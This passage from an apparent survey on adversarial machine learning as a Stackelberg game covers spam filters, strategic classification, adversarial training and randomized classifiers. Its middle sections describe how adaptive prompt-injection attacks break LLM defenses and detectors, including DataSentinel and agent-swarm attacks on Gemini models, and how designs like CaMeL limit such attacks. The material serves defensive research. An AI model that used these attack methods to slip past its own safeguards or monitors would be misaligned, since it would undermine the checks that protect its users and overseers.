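They tested three versions on four collections of real email, each sorted by date. They trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 and tested it on later mail, repeating this 20 times. They compared the three versions with four baselines. Two of these ignored the adversary, a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes by the widest margin it can, and logistic regression. The third was an SVM that allowed for worst-case changes to the features, and the fourth was a filter from a Nash equilibrium. They scored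 each filter by its F-measure, which combines the share of flagged mail that is spam with the share of spam caught.

The table counts statistically significant wins and losses for the Stackelberg filters over 80 comparisons, 20 time periods in each of the four collections. The versions differ in the assumed penalty for senders.

| Opponent | Logistic penalty | Linear penalty | Worst case for the developer |
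|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69–6 | 54–6 | 50–8 |
| Logistic regression | 57–5 | 48–6 | 29–0 |
| Worst-case SVM | 30–18 | 23–20 | 10–39 |
| Nash filter | 16–14 | 17–33 | 2–57 |

Anticipating the spammer clearly helped, but there is little evidence here that modeling the developer as a leader rather than a simultaneous player helps. The Nash filter beat both ordinary methods 72–0, and the best Stackelberg filter was about even with it. The filter that assumed senders want only to hurt the developer did worst of the three.

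The senders of these emails had also never seen the filters tested, so the experiment measures how well a filter copes with spam that changes over the years. Such change is related to a best response but weaker. Most of the methods did about equally well on the one collection that covered only about three months.

### When honest people have to play too

The rules a spam filter uses are often at least partly secret. Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that stay accurate even when everyone can read them. In their example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, so it starts admitting pupils based on how many books they have at home. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books to help their children get in.

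In the game, a person gets 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so a person who would otherwise be rejected changes his attributes only if that costs less than 2. The two sides' interests partly coincide, because both gain when a good student gets in.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases in which every state has a score, such as a number of books, and the cost of moving up is the difference in scores. Under any published rule, the people who end up accepted are those for whom reaching the lowest-scoring accepted state is worth the cost. The leader can therefore replace the rule with a single threshold on the score and do no worse. To find the threshold, she tries different values on sample data, allowing for everyone to move up by just under 2, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. With arbitrary costs, even getting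 close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still treats the global optimum as computationally intractable.

The threshold example changes if harmless senders can also reword their messages. At a threshold of 3, those who scored 3 or 4 can get down to 2 or below and pass, while no harmful message can. The filter again makes no errors, but 60 harmless senders have to do pointless rewording to get past it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) objects, using a similar threshold, that plainly qualified people have to make an extra effort only because others might cheat.

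To test their method, Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to 15 features and computed how spammers would respond. Their classifier beat an ordinary SVM once they allowed even a small amount of gaming, and still did when its assumed costs were somewhat wrong. Unlike Brückner and Scheffer's test, this one includes a response to the classifier, but the response comes from a formula rather than from actual spammers.

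A leader who doesn't know the costs can try to learn them from how people react. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) measures her progress by "Stackelberg regret", the gap between her average loss and the average loss she would have had under the best fixed rule, with people responding to that rule instead. If she keeps facing people drawn from the same population and this gap shrinks to zero, her play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium.

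### Adversarial training

An image classifier can fail because of changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and a simple attack cut that to 6.4%. Their remedy, adversarial training, aims to solve

minimize over *θ*: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

Here *θ* is the network's parameters, *x* an image and *y* its correct label. The attacker adds a change *δ* from the allowed set *S*, such as all changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. *L* is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. This is the bilevel problem with *F* = −*L*, since the attacker tries to raise the loss and the developer tries to lower it. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*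 (2022) writes it as a Stackelberg game and notes that an equilibrium exists if the payoff is continuous and both players' strategy sets are compact (roughly, bounded and including their edges).

Knowing that a solution exists doesn't help anyone find it, so developers approximate it with two loops.

1. Take a batch of training images and change each one at random within *S*.
2. In the inner loop, work out which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, take a small step that way, and pull the image back if it has left *S*. Repeat this several times.
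3. In the outer loop, adjust *θ* slightly to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. Go on to the next batch.

The inner loop is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer step treats the attack as fixed, although changing *θ* would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth enough and the inner loop has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the loss under attack fell steadily in their experiments.

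The digit classifier got 98.8% of unaltered images right and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, with changes of up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The same kind of network got 95.2% of unaltered photographs right after ordinary training, so the leader's defense again led to more mistakes on harmless inputs.

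### A weak attack in training gives a weak defense

The formula's guarantee covers every change in *S*, but training achieves it only if the inner loop finds the worst one. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, describe a CIFAR10 model trained with an inner loop that takes a single step. By the end of training, the model classified 94% of images correctly under that one-step attack, 1.5% under a ten-step attack and none under a stronger one. It classified only 75% of unaltered images correctly, fewer than under the attack it had trained on. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern and explained that a one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network learns to recognize them.

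Projected gradient descent (PGD) seems to search well. For several test images, runs from 100,000 random starting points ended with very similar losses. This suggests that other gradient-based methods won't do much better, though they could all miss a rare change to the image that raises the loss much more.

An attacker wants a misclassification, but the inner loop usually searches for the change that maximizes the loss. Robey and colleagues show that the change with the highest loss may not cause a misclassification, so even a perfect search can miss a successful attack. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels. One change to the input leaves the correct label with a probability just over 0.1% and every other label with about the same or less, so the loss is about 6.9 but the answer is still right. Another change gives the correct label 49.9% and a wrong one 50.1%, which makes the answer wrong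 with a loss of only about 0.7. A search for the highest loss picks the first change, so the attack appears to have failed.

Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different goals. The attacker maximizes the gap between the best wrong label's score and the correct label's score, while the developer keeps minimizing the usual loss. On nine leading models, their attack's results were within 0.2 percentage points of those from a standard test that needs much more computation. The method helped less in training, where the best model from each run was about as robust as with PGD, at roughly 44% accuracy against a strong attack. The main gain was stability, since PGD-trained models lost several percentage points of robustness late in training while the new ones barely declined.

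The choice of *S* also limits the result. The digit classifier was trained for changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply when changes went slightly beyond that. If changes of more than 0.5 are allowed, an attacker can turn any image uniformly gray, so no classifier could tell the digits apart. *S* is easy to write down for images. Developers have since used the same two loops on text, for example in DataSentinel, a detector of prompt injection, but it is much less clear which changes to allow there.

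### When taking turns works

Dalvi and colleagues tried to find the equilibrium by letting the spammer and the filter respond to each other for many rounds, but the process never settled. The spammer padded his mail with the most innocent-looking words, and when the filter stopped treating them as innocent, he switched to others. Once the old words no longer appeared in spam, the filter treated them as innocent again, so the defender's payoff alternated between two values.

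*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that adversarial training can fail in the same way. For example, a feature might average 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with an attacker who can shift it by 0.02. If the model gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts both classes so that their averages swap. A model retrained on this data gives the feature a negative weight, so the attacker shifts it the other way, and the weight changes sign every round. The game does have a pure Nash equilibrium, unlike some related games, and at that equilibrium the model ignores the feature.

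The defender in this loop responds to the last attack as though it would stay the same, so she isn't really leading. Balcan and colleagues also put the formula for the attacker's best response into her problem, so that she had to account for the attack each weight would provoke. They tested both methods on artificial data with 2,000 fragile features and one reliable feature that was right 70% of the time. Taking turns produced a model that was right on all of the unaltered data and none of it under attack. Including the formula produced a model that was right on 70% of the data in both cases.

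No such formula exists for a large neural network, but the defender can help matters by taking smaller steps. In an experiment with handwritten zeros and ones, taking turns worked about as well as anticipating the attack when the defender made only one small adjustment per round. It worked much worse with two or three adjustments, because she was fitting her model more closely to an attack that was about to change.

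Recent methods build on this by letting the follower learn faster than the leader. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the follower stays close to a best response while the leader changes slowly. The method ignores how the leader's changes affect that response, which would take a lot of computation to work out. As a result, in a game that isn't zero-sum, the players can settle at a point that isn't the leader's best commitment. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proves a stronger result for strategies small enough to write out as tables. With a penalty that keeps both players from extreme strategies, a slow leader and a fast follower converge to the game's only Stackelberg equilibrium.

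Without such conditions, success may depend on where training starts. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives conditions under which taking turns returns to the equilibrium from any sufficiently close starting point. One is that best responses change smoothly, which the sign-flipping attack violates because it reverses abruptly when a weight passes through zero. According to *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2026), gradient methods may diverge, cycle or stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. The paper's alternative uses curvature to reject false solutions and reached a valid local equilibrium in all 500 simulated trials. Ties can also prevent convergence. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) gives a small game with one leader and two followers in which the followers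 have many equally stable responses, and a leader who adjusts to whichever one she happens to see may never reach the solution.

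## What does the model predict for a safeguard that never changes, and do experiments agree?

Adversarial training ends when the developer releases the model. The defense's strength then depends on the best attack anyone can find, which may be very different from the attacks the developer tested.

### The worst-case value

Let *d* be a fixed defense and *A*(*B*) the set of attacks that an attacker can find and carry out with budget *B*. The budget covers everything that limits him, including time, computing power, skill, number of tries and knowledge of the defense. Write *s*(*a*, *d*) for the share of his goals that attack *a* achieves against *d*. He chooses a best response, so his success is

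*S*(*d*, *B*) = max over *a* in *A*(*B*) of *s*(*a*, *d*).

A larger budget adds attacks to the set and removes none, so the attacker's success can only rise or stay the same. A test covers only some of the attacks in the set, so its best result is a lower bound on *S*(*d*, *B*), and its average result may be much lower. Failed attacks alone can't give an upper bound unless the tester has tried every attack in the set.

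Suppose 100 attacks are publicly known, and each works on every harmful request if there is no defense.

| Defense | Average success of the known attacks | Best known attack | Best attack after more searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A: blocks 99 attacks and misses one | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| B: blocks all 100 but misses a reworded version of one | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| C: stops 80% of harmful requests, however they are worded | 20% | 20% | 20% |

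An attacker who can search gets everything he wants against defenses A and B, just as he would with no defense, but only a fifth of it against C. This is true even though B is the best defense on average and C is the worst.

The inequalities follow from the definitions, so no experiment could refute them. Experiments can measure how much better the best attack is than the published ones, and how much searching it takes to find it.

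### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues measured this gap for 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defenses were of four types:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add markers or instructions to the model's input.
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
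- **Filtering:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect suspicious text.
- **Secret knowledge:** DataSentinel and MELON run a hidden check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

The researchers used four kinds of attack, and for each defense they picked the methods they thought most likely to work. All four kinds repeatedly propose inputs, score the results and improve on the most promising attempts. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to decide which pieces of text to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for progress. The search method uses one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to grade the results, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth kind relied on human attackers, more than 500 of whom competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

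The most uniform results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email and calendars) reads text that may contain planted instructions. The table gives the share of 80 scenarios in which the attacker succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, first with the benchmark's standard fixed attack and then with the adaptive search. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the agent completed.

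| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without any defense.

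Training-based defenses did no better. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from the reported 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case tested. On a benchmark of harmful requests, it succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, and according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), they needed only three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation.

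With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defense. A developer who relied on it would have given every version a perfect score and couldn't have told which defenses helped. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with Protect AI.

The human competition shows the difference between an average attack and the best one. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defense and 0.4% worked with MELON. MELON therefore helps a lot against a typical contestant, but an attacker who learns of a successful submission can reuse it.

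People also found attacks that the automated search missed. Both tried the same 29 scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. An evaluation that used only the search would have missed nine breakable scenarios. The comparison favors the humans because it counts hundreds of people as one attacker and gives the search only one run. Of the three people who each attempted all 29 scenarios alone, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

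These results don't predict how often ordinary attackers will succeed. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, not how hard it would be. Their search also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a company could keep hidden. Because they generally followed each defense's original test procedure, the success rates can't be used to rank all 12 defenses. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which stop unsophisticated attackers and are easy to install.

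### A detector designed as a game

Most of the 12 defenses had been tested against attackers who didn't adapt. DataSentinel's failure is more interesting because its designers modeled an adaptive attacker from the start.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on known-answer detection. Before the main model reads a document, a separate detector model receives it along with an instruction to repeat a secret key, such as seven random letters, and ignore everything else. If the document is clean, the detector repeats the key. If it contains planted instructions, the detector may follow those instead, and the missing key reveals the attack. Because this works better when planted instructions easily distract the detector, Liu and colleagues trained theirs to be more easily distracted by them.

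An attacker who knows about the detector needs a document that misleads the main model but still lets the detector repeat the key. In simplified notation, the training problem is

minimize over *g*: average of { max over *x* of [ −*ℓ*(*k*, *g*(*x*)) − *α* × *ℓ*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) ] } + *β* × average of *ℓ*(*k*, *g*(*c*)).

- *g* is the detector and *f* is the main model.
- *x* is a document with planted instructions and *c* is a clean one.
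- *k* is the secret key and *y* is the answer the attacker wants from the main model.
- *ℓ* is a loss that is large when a model is unlikely to produce the given text.
- *α* and *β* set the relative importance of the terms.

The attacker chooses *x* to make both losses in the square brackets small, so that the detector repeats the key and the main model gives the answer the attacker wants. The developer adjusts *g* so that the detector fails to repeat the key on the attacker's documents but still repeats it on clean ones.

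Liu and colleagues optimized one short string that joined the planted instructions to every document, because solving the attacker's part separately for each document would have taken too long. They ran ten search steps for the simulated attacker in each of three training rounds. The whole process took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

The detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of the documents in any test with nine existing attacks. Liu and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks, and the detector missed at most 6% of those, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative. It missed 87% in that case, because the attacker could change the answer without planting any instructions. A version trained without the simulated attacker missed up to 98%, so anticipating the attacker clearly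 helped.

Nasr and colleagues then attacked DataSentinel with reinforcement learning. The user asked the main model either to judge sentiment or to detect spam, and the attacker had to make it do the other task. In Liu and colleagues' own strongest test, the detector had missed only 1% of documents when the user wanted spam detection and the attacker wanted sentiment. The new attacker bypassed the detector in every case, and the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if there had been no defense.

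The attacker did badly at first. Midway through training, it found a few inputs that partly worked and then improved them quickly. A tester who had stopped early would have concluded that the detector was secure. The attacker did have help, because its score depended partly on how readily the detector repeated the secret key, information an outsider wouldn't normally have.

The training problem takes a maximum over attacks, but only over those the simulated attacker could find. Like the image classifiers trained against a one-step attack, the resulting committed defense was good against a weak attacker but had no guarantee against a stronger one.

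A stronger simulated attacker might not have made this design secure, however. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes a structural flaw in known-answer detection that fine-tuning and adversarial training can't easily fix. If that is right, every detector the developer could have chosen was breakable, and better training would mainly have revealed the problem sooner.

OpenAI has since tried training against a much stronger follower. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by playing each other. OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, and found that robustness improved when it increased the attacker's search, the amount of self-play and the range of training situations together. The attacker was trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages,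 so the results are weaker evidence about those.

### Stronger attackers against newer models

By the fall of 2026, many older tests had stopped finding weaknesses. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that had succeeded in a public competition worked when testers reused them against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a stronger attacker would still succeed.

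The experiment used 100 scenarios in which planted text tries to make an agent use a tool unrelated to the user's request. Eight teams of two attacking agents worked on each scenario, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 tries in total. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 tries |
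|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

In the bottom row, none of the three Flash models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, so a tester who had only those weaker models would have found no weakness. When Argon was the attacker and had the full 320 tries, attacks succeeded in a third of the scenarios.

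Attack success cannot fall between 150 tries and 320, because the longer search includes the shorter one. It can fall when one attacking model replaces another, even if the new model is better overall, because the new model may miss something that the weaker one finds. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash when attacking Gemini 3.7 Flash.

A fixed defense also lets attackers reuse what they learn. Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios within 150 tries when it started without a library of strategies and couldn't build one. When it could save the strategies that worked and use them in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%.

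A fixed defense can be much better than its predecessors and still not be secure. Against the strongest attacker, the failure rate fell from 99% for the oldest Gemini model to 34% for the newest. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround Google's models, and the planted instructions asked for mostly harmless actions. Their figures therefore measure how well the models themselves resist planted instructions, not how often attackers could harm users of the finished products.

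### Giving the attacker fewer options

A fixed defense can succeed in this game. *S*(*d*, *B*) is high only if some available attack works, and a developer can commit to a design that makes whole groups of attacks impossible. In the example with two targets, adding a second guard left the attacker with nothing to gain, even though the guards never moved.

A few lines of ordinary code can sometimes stop an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was a filter in the application code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

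That is strong evidence, but the test was finite. If the attacks had been a random sample, the result would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 5,000 attacks of that kind would succeed. That figure would describe a typical attack from the same source, and the best attack could still succeed.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to agents that use tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it separates planning from reading:

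1. A planning model sees the user's request, but not the untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short computer program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from an email or a web page, a second model reads the text and extracts it. This model has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels each extracted value with information about its source and permitted uses. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against security rules written in code.

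Suppose a user asks an agent to find the amount due in a landlord's email and pay it to the landlord's saved account. Text planted in the email can't add a step that deletes files or pays someone else, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. The planted text could still make the second model report the wrong amount, so a rule might require the user to confirm any payment whose amount came from an email.

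CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan, however persuasive it is. Protecting the values that pass through the plan is harder and depends on the rules. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that click and type on a screen. These agents need plans with many branches to cover what might appear. An attacker who controls part of a web page can deceive the model that interprets the screen, so that the agent follows a branch that is in the plan but serves the attacker. Rules for these agents are also hard to write, since a click can mean almost anything. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the adapted design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

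The loss in completed tasks is smaller when the tools are well defined. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and adds that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. CaMeL's developers showed that information can still leak indirectly, for instance through errors that an attacker triggers. CaMeL also doesn't stop planted text from making a summary misleading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers systems of several agents, in which planted text can pass from one agent to another.

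Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Their 12 results therefore don't cover the kind of fixed defense that looks most promising in the game. They also caution that such designs suit only some tasks. For example, the planner can't always choose the right next step in advance if that step depends on what an email says.

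### Proofs and tests

Because these designs rely on ordinary software, researchers can sometimes prove a limit on what an attacker can do. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) does this for agents that plan before reading untrusted text. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys planted instructions. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing more about private data from it than he could from the imaginary one.

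One theorem concerns a monitor outside the model that permanently removes every tool planted instructions could use, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. For instance, an agent that summarizes email would lose the ability to open web pages, because it could use them to send private data to an attacker's site. Dongol proved that planted text then causes no additional leaks, no matter what text the model mistakes for an instruction. A proof-checking program verified the argument.

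The theorem assumes that each planted instruction leads to a single tool call, and that the moments when the model obeys don't depend on private data or on the monitor's replies. It covers an attacker who sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing. It doesn't cover attacks that leak nothing, such as one that only deletes files. A monitor that blocked every tool call would also pass the test, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

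There is still little evidence of how well most defenses of this kind withstand adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. With a small language model as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, although the agent also completed far fewer tasks, 27% instead of 45%.

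The special attack's low success rate reflects the quality of the attack more than the strength of Progent. An attacker choosing a best response can always use the standard attack instead, so his success rate is at least 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may have been weak and that a better one could still succeed.

CaMeL and Progent are not designed to stop jailbreaks, because the planner treats the user's request as trusted and the answer itself may be harmful. Code can check an answer for a known password, but dangerous instructions can be worded in too many ways to check for like this. So developers still rely largely on trained models to recognize them, and an attacker can keep searching for wording that those models miss.

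## When does randomizing a defense help?

In the example with one guard and two targets, a random schedule with the right weights beat every fixed one. Developers have tried the same idea on classifiers. A randomized defense chooses part of its behavior at random each time someone uses it. In one simple version, called a mixture or a randomized ensemble, the defender trains several classifiers and draws one at random for each input. In the game, this is a mixed strategy whose pure strategies are the individual classifiers.

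Some theorists have proved that a randomized classifier can beat any fixed one, and others that some fixed classifier always does at least as well as any randomized one. These results seem to conflict, but both are correct because they concern different games.

### Two classifiers and one input

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with a single input, which two classifiers, *f*₁ and *f*₂, both label correctly. The attacker may change the input slightly. One allowed change fools *f*₁ and another fools *f*₂, but none fools both.

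A classifier's adversarial risk, or "risk" for short, is its error rate when the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to every input. If the defender commits to either *f*₁ or *f*₂, the attacker makes the change that fools that classifier, so the risk is 1. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between them for each input, he has to choose a change before he knows which classifier will run. He picks the right change half the time, so the risk falls to 1/2. This is matching pennies again, with the attacker trying to match the defender's choice of classifier.

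An even mixture of ten classifiers, each with a separate weak spot, has a risk of 1/10. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct an extreme case with infinitely many classifiers, each of which the attacker can fool only by moving the input to one particular point. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, but an even mixture of them has a risk of 0.

Randomizing among classifiers doesn't help if their weak spots coincide. Suppose the classifiers' boundaries are nested, like contour lines on a map. A change that moves an input across the farther boundary also moves it across the nearer one, so an attacker who can fool two of these classifiers separately can fool both at once.

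### The matching penny gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure the benefit of mixing with what they call the matching penny gap. For a given mixture and a given input, the gap is

(total probability of the classifiers the attacker can fool individually) − (largest total probability of classifiers he can fool with a single change)

In the one-input case, the attacker can fool either classifier separately, for a total of 1, but any single change to the input fools only half of the mixture. The gap is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

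Write *R*(*h*) for the risk of a single classifier *h*, *R*(*mixture*) for the risk of the mixture, and *π*(*x*, *y*) for the gap at an input *x* with correct label *y*. Their Theorem 3.2 is

*R*(*mixture*) = average over *h* of *R*(*h*) − average over (*x*, *y*) of *π*(*x*, *y*),

where the first average uses the mixture's own probabilities. In words, the risk of a mixture is the average risk of its members minus the average gap. The proof is mostly a matter of counting. The average risk counts every classifier that the attacker could fool if he knew which one would run. Since he doesn't know, he has to settle for the one change that fools as much of the mixture as possible. The gap is the difference.

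The gap is never negative, so a mixture is never worse than the average of its members. But a defender who doesn't randomize will use her best classifier, so mixing beats the best single classifier only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the average risk and the best risk.

### An example with straight lines

In a second example, the data lie at four points in a plane. Half of the data is at one positive point, and a sixth is at each of three negative points, one below the positive point and one on each side of it. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. The defender can use only linear classifiers, which split the plane with a straight line and label everything on one side positive.

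No line can protect the positive point, the bottom point and a side point at once. Leaving the positive point exposed gives a risk of at least 1/2, so the best lines protect it and leave two of the negative points exposed, for a risk of 1/3. The table shows two such lines and a fair coin toss between them.

| Point | Share of data | Error rate of line 1 | Error rate of line 2 | Error rate of the mixture |
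|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive point | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First side point | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second side point | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bottom point | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Risk** | | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/4** |

The whole improvement comes from the bottom point. The attacker can push it across either line but not both at once, because each requires a different direction, so the gap there is 1/2. Averaged over all the data, the improvement is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, which lowers 1/3 to 1/4. At the side points, the attacker can fool only one of the lines, so mixing just averages a success and a failure.

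### How to weight two classifiers

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) derives the exact condition under which mixing two classifiers helps. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the classifiers' risks, and let *s* be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. Mixing beats both classifiers if and only if *s* > |*r*₁ − *r*₂|. The best mixture then uses each classifier with equal probability and has a risk of (*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *s*)/2.

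Suppose the two classifiers have risks of 40% and 50%. If *s* is 20%, the even mixture has a risk of 35%, which is lower than either classifier's. If *s* is 5%, the mixture's risk is 42.5%, so the defender should use the first classifier alone.

Even when one classifier is better, giving it, say, 60% of the draws is never the best choice. On an input where the classifiers have separate weak spots, the attacker aims at the classifier more likely to run, so moving away from 50% in either direction makes the attack more reliable. On all other inputs, the risk either changes linearly with the weights or stays the same. The total risk is therefore lowest either at 50% or when one classifier gets all the draws. The guard needed a 75–25 split because that attacker chose between two targets with different values, whereas this one attacks every input.

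Dbouk and Shanbhag also showed that when mixing two classifiers helps, the mixture still has at least half the risk of the riskier one. A defender therefore gains nothing by adding a classifier twice as risky as the one she already has, however different their weaknesses are.

### Attacks that cost something

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made the broadest claim for randomizing in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They studied classifiers with two labels and an attacker who is penalized for changing inputs. In one version of their game, the attacker's payoff is the error rate minus *λ* times the share of inputs he changes, where *λ* is between 0 and 1. In another, the penalty depends on the average distance he moves them.

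The game includes a penalty for changing inputs because the attacker would otherwise have no reason to avoid changes that achieve nothing. That can produce a trivial equilibrium. For example, if the two classes form overlapping bell curves, the attacker can push every input toward the boundary between them. The boundary is still in the best place, so neither player gains by deviating.

Pinot and colleagues proved that no pure Nash equilibrium exists when the attacker is penalized for moving inputs. The attacker then moves only inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. Once he has moved all the positive inputs out of the strip on the positive side, the defender does better by labeling that strip negative. But then his attack is no longer a best response, so he changes it and the cycle repeats, as it did with the spammer and the filter. The lack of a pure equilibrium doesn't prove that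 the defender should randomize, because in some games only the attacker needs to.

Their second theorem concerns any fixed classifier *h*₁ and the classifier *h*₂ that does best against the attacker's best response to *h*₁. A mixture that gives most of the weight to *h*₁ and a little to *h*₂ always does better than *h*₁ alone, even after the attacker adapts to the mixture.

Randomizing helps here because attacks carry a penalty, *λ*. Suppose *λ* is 0.2 and the mixture uses *h*₁ 90% of the time. Against *h*₁ alone, a successful change earned the attacker 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Against the mixture, a change that fools only *h*₁ earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A change that fools only *h*₂ would earn 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the attacker doesn't make it. In the version with a penalty for each changed input, the theorem requires the weight on *h*₂ to be less than *λ*. The improvement can't exceed that weight, so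 the guaranteed advantage shrinks to zero as *λ* does. The theorem gives a new mixture for each fixed classifier, which is a weaker result than finding one mixture that beats them all.

People who game a published decision rule also incur costs for the changes they make. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proved that the best randomized rule is more accurate than the best fixed one under certain conditions. It is never less accurate, because a fixed rule is a randomized rule that uses only the probabilities 0 and 1. Randomizing could help in Hardt and colleagues' game, for example, because a rule that decides borderline cases by coin toss gives people less reason to game it. A person who would accept a cost of up to 2 for certain acceptance would accept a cost of only up to 1 for a 50% chance of it.

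### When both players randomize

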